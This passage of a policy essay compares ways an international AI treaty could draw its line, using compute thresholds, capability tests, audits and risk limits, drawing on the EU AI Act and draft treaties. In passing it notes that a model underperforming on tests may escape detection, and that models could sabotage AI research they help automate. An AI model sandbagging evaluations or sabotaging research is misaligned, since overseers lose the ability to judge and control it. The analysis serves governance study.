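2. The developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).
3. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts.

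Under a separate rule for modified models, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the full duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the threshold compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission's AI Office knew of no modification that large. The post-training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is about 33 times lower than this cutoff.

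The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the Act's compute thresholds because they reduce a model to a single number and so depart from technologically neutral law. A rule tied to one way of building models does become less effective when developers find another. The Commission can designate smaller models, which partly answers the objection, as long as officials learn about those models.

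The second step, the right to contest, is the weak one for a reservation, because a developer seeking to escape a ban would have to show that its model was harmless before training it, using a forecast that suited its own interests. The third step, the power to add models, transfers better, although it applies only after a model has been built. A newly designated developer takes on extra duties under the Act, but under a reservation it would have to hand over a model that it had built legally. A treaty could keep the power to add models and mostly drop the right to contest, which would reserve anything that crosses either line.

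The EU's experience also shows how much staff and evidence a combined rule needs. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

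But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a treaty body covering ten companies and three dangers would need about 65 evaluators. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter criticising the fact that the strictest duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check developers' compute figures and test results.

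There is also no official standard for the tests. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models. Martino Lena adds that developers still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. If the same were true under a reservation, each country's developers would in effect choose where the capability line fell.

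### Compute chooses, inspectors test

Another design uses a compute threshold to trigger audits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which auditors would examine the models, information security and governance of any developer planning a run above the threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

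The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar arrangement between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where inspectors approve runs in advance and can test unfinished models. But it forbids all runs above 10^24 FLOP whatever the tests show, while the Conditional AI Safety Treaty apparently lets a developer whose audits go well continue at any scale. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is therefore closer to licensing than to reservation.

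Without a ceiling, the decision rests on evaluations, which Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as an immature science. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. They also describe a disagreement about what results mean. Luca Righetti, who studies such tests, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a non-expert make a weapon. He therefore wants to develop tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI.

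Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted an early treaty on a compute cap, would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Both positions have since run into problems. Waiting for proof of danger could take a long time, since the trial with 153 novices was too small to settle the question. Developers could honestly provide evidence of safety for few frontier models, because nobody can yet put an upper bound on what a model can do, so a treaty that required it would in effect be a ban.

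Inspectors who can halt work also need both sides' trust. The safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are in Europe, North America, Japan and Singapore. A treaty with China would have to include a Chinese body, and the network would need a rule for cases where the American and Chinese members disagree about a pause.

### Capability measurements adjust the inputs

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a different set of combinations in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote them for US regulation but consider them promising for international use too. They describe them as tentative ideas, produced in less than a week. A government could introduce the four options mostly in order of difficulty.

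The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. This is purely an input rule, and Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap.

The second option lets training resume within fixed shares of compute. A company might have to use at least 70% for serving customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so they would check that the company published nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would gain little by secretly doing capabilities work there, because its competitors could read the results.

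The government would then measure how capable the companies' models were, perhaps with a general index that included some private tests, and adjust the shares. If models improved faster than it wanted, it could raise the minimum share for customers or safety. The government would not need to know in advance how much capability a given amount of compute produces, because it could correct its mistakes as it went.

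Such corrections work only if early mistakes are survivable. The government would learn that the shares were too generous only after a company had trained a more capable model. It would also have to tell whether a high score reflected a real change or chance, which was not possible with Claude Fable 5.2's high score on the Epoch index. If it tightened the shares after every high score, it would often be reacting to noise, but waiting for two or three more models would delay the correction by months.

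The unrestricted amounts are also large for a rule meant to reserve frontier development. A company with 100,000 H100s would have 5,000 left for unrestricted work, enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. The second option would slow a company down without barring it from any kind of work.

The third option, which Lifland and colleagues offer as an alternative to the second, limits the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. They would enforce this limit by age, and would let companies use only models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The delay would slow the feedback from each round of AI research by AI into the next, and would postpone the point at which a model was both able to sabotage the research and in a position to do so.

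An age limit is much easier to check than a capability score, because records of chip use show roughly when training ended. It also adjusts to the pace of progress. With the Epoch index rising 14 points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the frontier. If progress were twice as fast, it would be 21 points behind. A fixed compute limit, by contrast, becomes weaker as methods improve.

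But an age limit only delays the use of capabilities, without forbidding any. It also needs a definition of when training ends. Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into the much stronger K3.1 Pro through post-training alone, so a rule that counted from the end of pre-training would let companies use a newly post-trained model almost at once. Auditors would also have to recognise which of a model's tasks were AI research. A treaty could allow only the international body to use models younger than nine months for AI research, so that the boundary of the reserved activity would move automatically as models aged. Lifland and colleagues do not propose this, and it would still leave rivals free to train the models.

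### A risk assessment decides

Lifland and colleagues regard all these rules as imperfect substitutes for limiting risk, which their fourth option would do directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum. They give the example of a 1% limit on existential risk per month, where *existential risk* means roughly the chance of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

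Under this approach, companies would benefit from anything that made their work safer. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might agree to use methods that were ten times less efficient but safer, because this would lower every company's estimated risk. A company with strong evidence of safety could go ahead with a more capable model and use it for safety research or other beneficial work, which a compute limit would forbid.

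The example also shows how hard it is to choose the number. A risk of 1% a month, if it stayed constant, would add up to:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11.4% in a year

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45% in five years

That figure would be for one company. By comparison, Koessler and colleagues report that UK nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 0.01% risk of death per year. The yearly figure for AI would be more than a thousand times higher, and the outcome would be far worse. Lifland and colleagues may have meant the number only as an illustration, and someone who thinks the current risk is even higher might see it as an improvement. Governments that disagree this widely about the danger are unlikely to agree on a limit.

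Other industries can use such limits because they have data on failures. US aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate the rate from tests of parts and records of past flights. AI has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a monthly rate. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a risk limit rewards companies for producing low estimates. Lifland and colleagues concede that subjective assessments make this option more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than the others. Rival states would also have reason to distrust each other's assessors.

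Some drafters have nevertheless based a reservation on risk. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others in which only an international joint laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Above an "unacceptable" level, even the laboratory would have to stop until better safety measures existed. A treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge has the same structure but uses compute, reserving development for a joint laboratory from 10^23 FLOP and banning it completely from 2.5 × 10^25. Developers can tell before they start work whether a model would cross Bilge's limits, though the risk levels are closer to what people want to prevent.

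Risk estimates are probably more useful in the indirect role that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Experts could use them to decide where a treaty should set its compute and capability limits, as US nuclear regulators use risk limits to decide which safety measures to require. Governments would then argue about the risk once, during negotiations, instead of every time a company wanted to train a model.

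### Who can move the line?

Every combination needs someone to revise it, because the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. The table compares how often different laws and proposals would allow a revision. The last column shows how far the compute needed for a given capability would fall between revisions if it fell by a factor of 3 to 10 each year.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | How soon | Fall in compute needed |
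|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Head of the technical body | At once in an emergency, for 30 days | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Heim and Koessler | Regulators | Every couple of months | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| Draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil | Governments, meeting in Geneva | At least once a year | 3 to 10 times |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No deadline, unchanged since 2023 | 27 to 1,000 times |
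| Finke | Governments, advised by a new organisation | After five years | 243 to 100,000 times |

A treaty that restricted research would slow this decline, so the figures for the slower procedures are probably too high. But a hundredfold margin could still disappear before governments following the slowest procedures had made one change.

The EU is an example of how a revision can stall without anyone rejecting it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission can do without a new law. In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) announced six studies by outside experts, including one on compute thresholds and one on how to identify high-impact capabilities. An internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk,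 according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. In July, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The threshold is still 10^25 in the official amended text. Uuk, summarizing the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states discuss the Act, mentions no decision on the threshold.

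The delay has done limited harm because a developer whose model crosses an outdated threshold only takes on extra duties. Under a reservation, the limit would usually need to come down, and developers who would lose from a lower limit would have a strong incentive to prolong the review.

The emergency power in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids such a delay at first, but if either the United States or China blocks the change, the looser limit returns after 30 days. A government that wants a weaker treaty therefore need only withhold its agreement, because better methods will allow more capable AI within the same limit. Drafters could instead require a yearly reduction, for example to a third of the previous limit, which would take effect unless both countries voted to stop it. They would need to agree on the rate in advance, when they know least about how fast methods will improve.

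### When should a limit be relaxed?

Developers and governments will also want to know when a limit might rise. Finke examined eight earlier treaty arrangements, mostly on weapons and the environment, and found that none named a specific achievement that would end it. They mainly set a term or let members withdraw. Finke compares several conditions that an AI treaty might use instead and grades each on *accuracy*, meaning how well it shows that the danger has passed, and on verifiability:

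| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium |

Choosing a condition for lifting the limit involves much the same trade-off as choosing between compute and capability. Everyone can agree that a date has arrived, but the date doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety is what matters, but governments could argue about it for years. A record without incidents is easy to confirm, but it covers the weaker models that the treaty allows, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

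Even a precise safety test can give a misleading result. In an example from Finke, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty's limit had been raised after the first result, it would have been raised too soon.

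Scher and colleagues suggest strict conditions for lifting their restrictions but leave the details open. The conditions include a field of safety research with years of success, expert agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. Finke would postpone the choice of conditions, giving a new organisation five years to propose them. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

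Finke gives accuracy the most weight, ahead of national sovereignty and verifiability, assuming that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke partly acknowledges a weakness in the five-year plan. Because data and methods keep improving, a fixed compute limit becomes less strict in practice from the first day. After five years at today's pace, it could allow models far more capable than the ones it originally banned.

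Finke points out that a capability limit would not need such a condition if it captured the danger accurately, because methods could improve without changing which abilities were forbidden. But nobody has yet specified capability levels that developers could not game, so Finke prefers a limit that is easier to verify, with conditions for relaxing it.

### Four hypothetical models

Four hypothetical models show where each kind of line fails. The input line forbids training above 10^24 FLOP. The capability line forbids any model that can take over a defended network unaided or greatly help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The combined line, loosely based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, keeps the ban above 10^24 FLOP but allows exemptions for specialised systems. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors test each model and reserve any that cross the capability line.

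| Model | Input line | Capability line | Combined line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large general model, 10^26 FLOP, dangerous | Closed before training | Closed, but only once tests reveal the danger | Closed before training |
| Small model distilled from it, 2 × 10^23 FLOP, dangerous | Open (error) | Closed if someone tests it | Closed if the inspectors' tests work |
| Self-driving model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, harmless | Closed (error) | Open | Open if the authority grants an exemption |
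| Small biology model, 5 × 10^21 FLOP, dangerous | Open (error) | Closed if a suitable test exists and someone runs it | Open (error) |

With the large general model, the main difference is timing. The input line stops the developer before it buys much of the equipment. Under the capability line, the developer may finish the model before anyone knows that it should not exist, and a model that underperforms in tests may never be caught. The combined line does no better than the input line here, because the limit on compute is enough to prohibit the model. It would also block an equally large model that would have been harmless, and nobody would find out because the model would never be built.

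The distilled model can attack networks almost as well as its teacher, but 100 H100s could train it in about 23 days. The capability line covers it in principle, though an authority would first have to find it among the thousands of small models that people train. The combined line solves that problem by making developers report any run of this size. But if inspectors check the model only at the end of training, the developer may already have made copies.

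Drafters could correct the input line by adding the teacher's compute to the student's, as Aguirre proposes. The line would then cover the distilled model before it was trained, but it would also cover a harmless model that had learned only translation from the same teacher. In the EU, a smaller version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the distilled model would be far below the level at which the Commission presumes systemic risk, so the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it as posing such a risk.

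The self-driving model is the clearest case for letting capability evidence overrule compute, because its abilities are much easier to forecast than a general model's. It learns from road video and produces steering and braking commands, so inspectors can tell from the plan alone that it will not write malicious software. EU lawmakers avoided the problem by limiting the systemic-risk rules to models that can do "a wide range of distinct tasks" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*).

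A company seeking an exemption must still wait for permission and show inspectors its data. Developers could also use exemptions to evade the rules, since a general language model trained further on driving may keep its other abilities. The authority could limit exemptions to models trained from the beginning on driving data, but this would forbid a method that might make safer cars.

The combined line would not catch the biology model. The model learns from genetic sequences and can suggest changes that make a virus more dangerous, but it cannot hold a conversation or write a program. A run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP takes less than four days on 16 H100s, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring. Nobody has to report the run, so inspectors never test the model. A general index would also miss it, because the model would score close to zero on most of the questions. The EU's rules on systemic risk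 would probably not apply either, since the model does only one kind of task.

A capability line could cover the model, but only with a way to learn that it exists and a test for biological design. Anterola and colleagues could not set even a basic threshold in that field.

Drafters could add a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data. The 2023 US executive order set one at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, but this model would fall below that too. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover much ordinary medical research done on equipment that many universities own. At that scale, controls on the DNA and laboratory work needed to make a pathogen would probably do more good than a limit on training.
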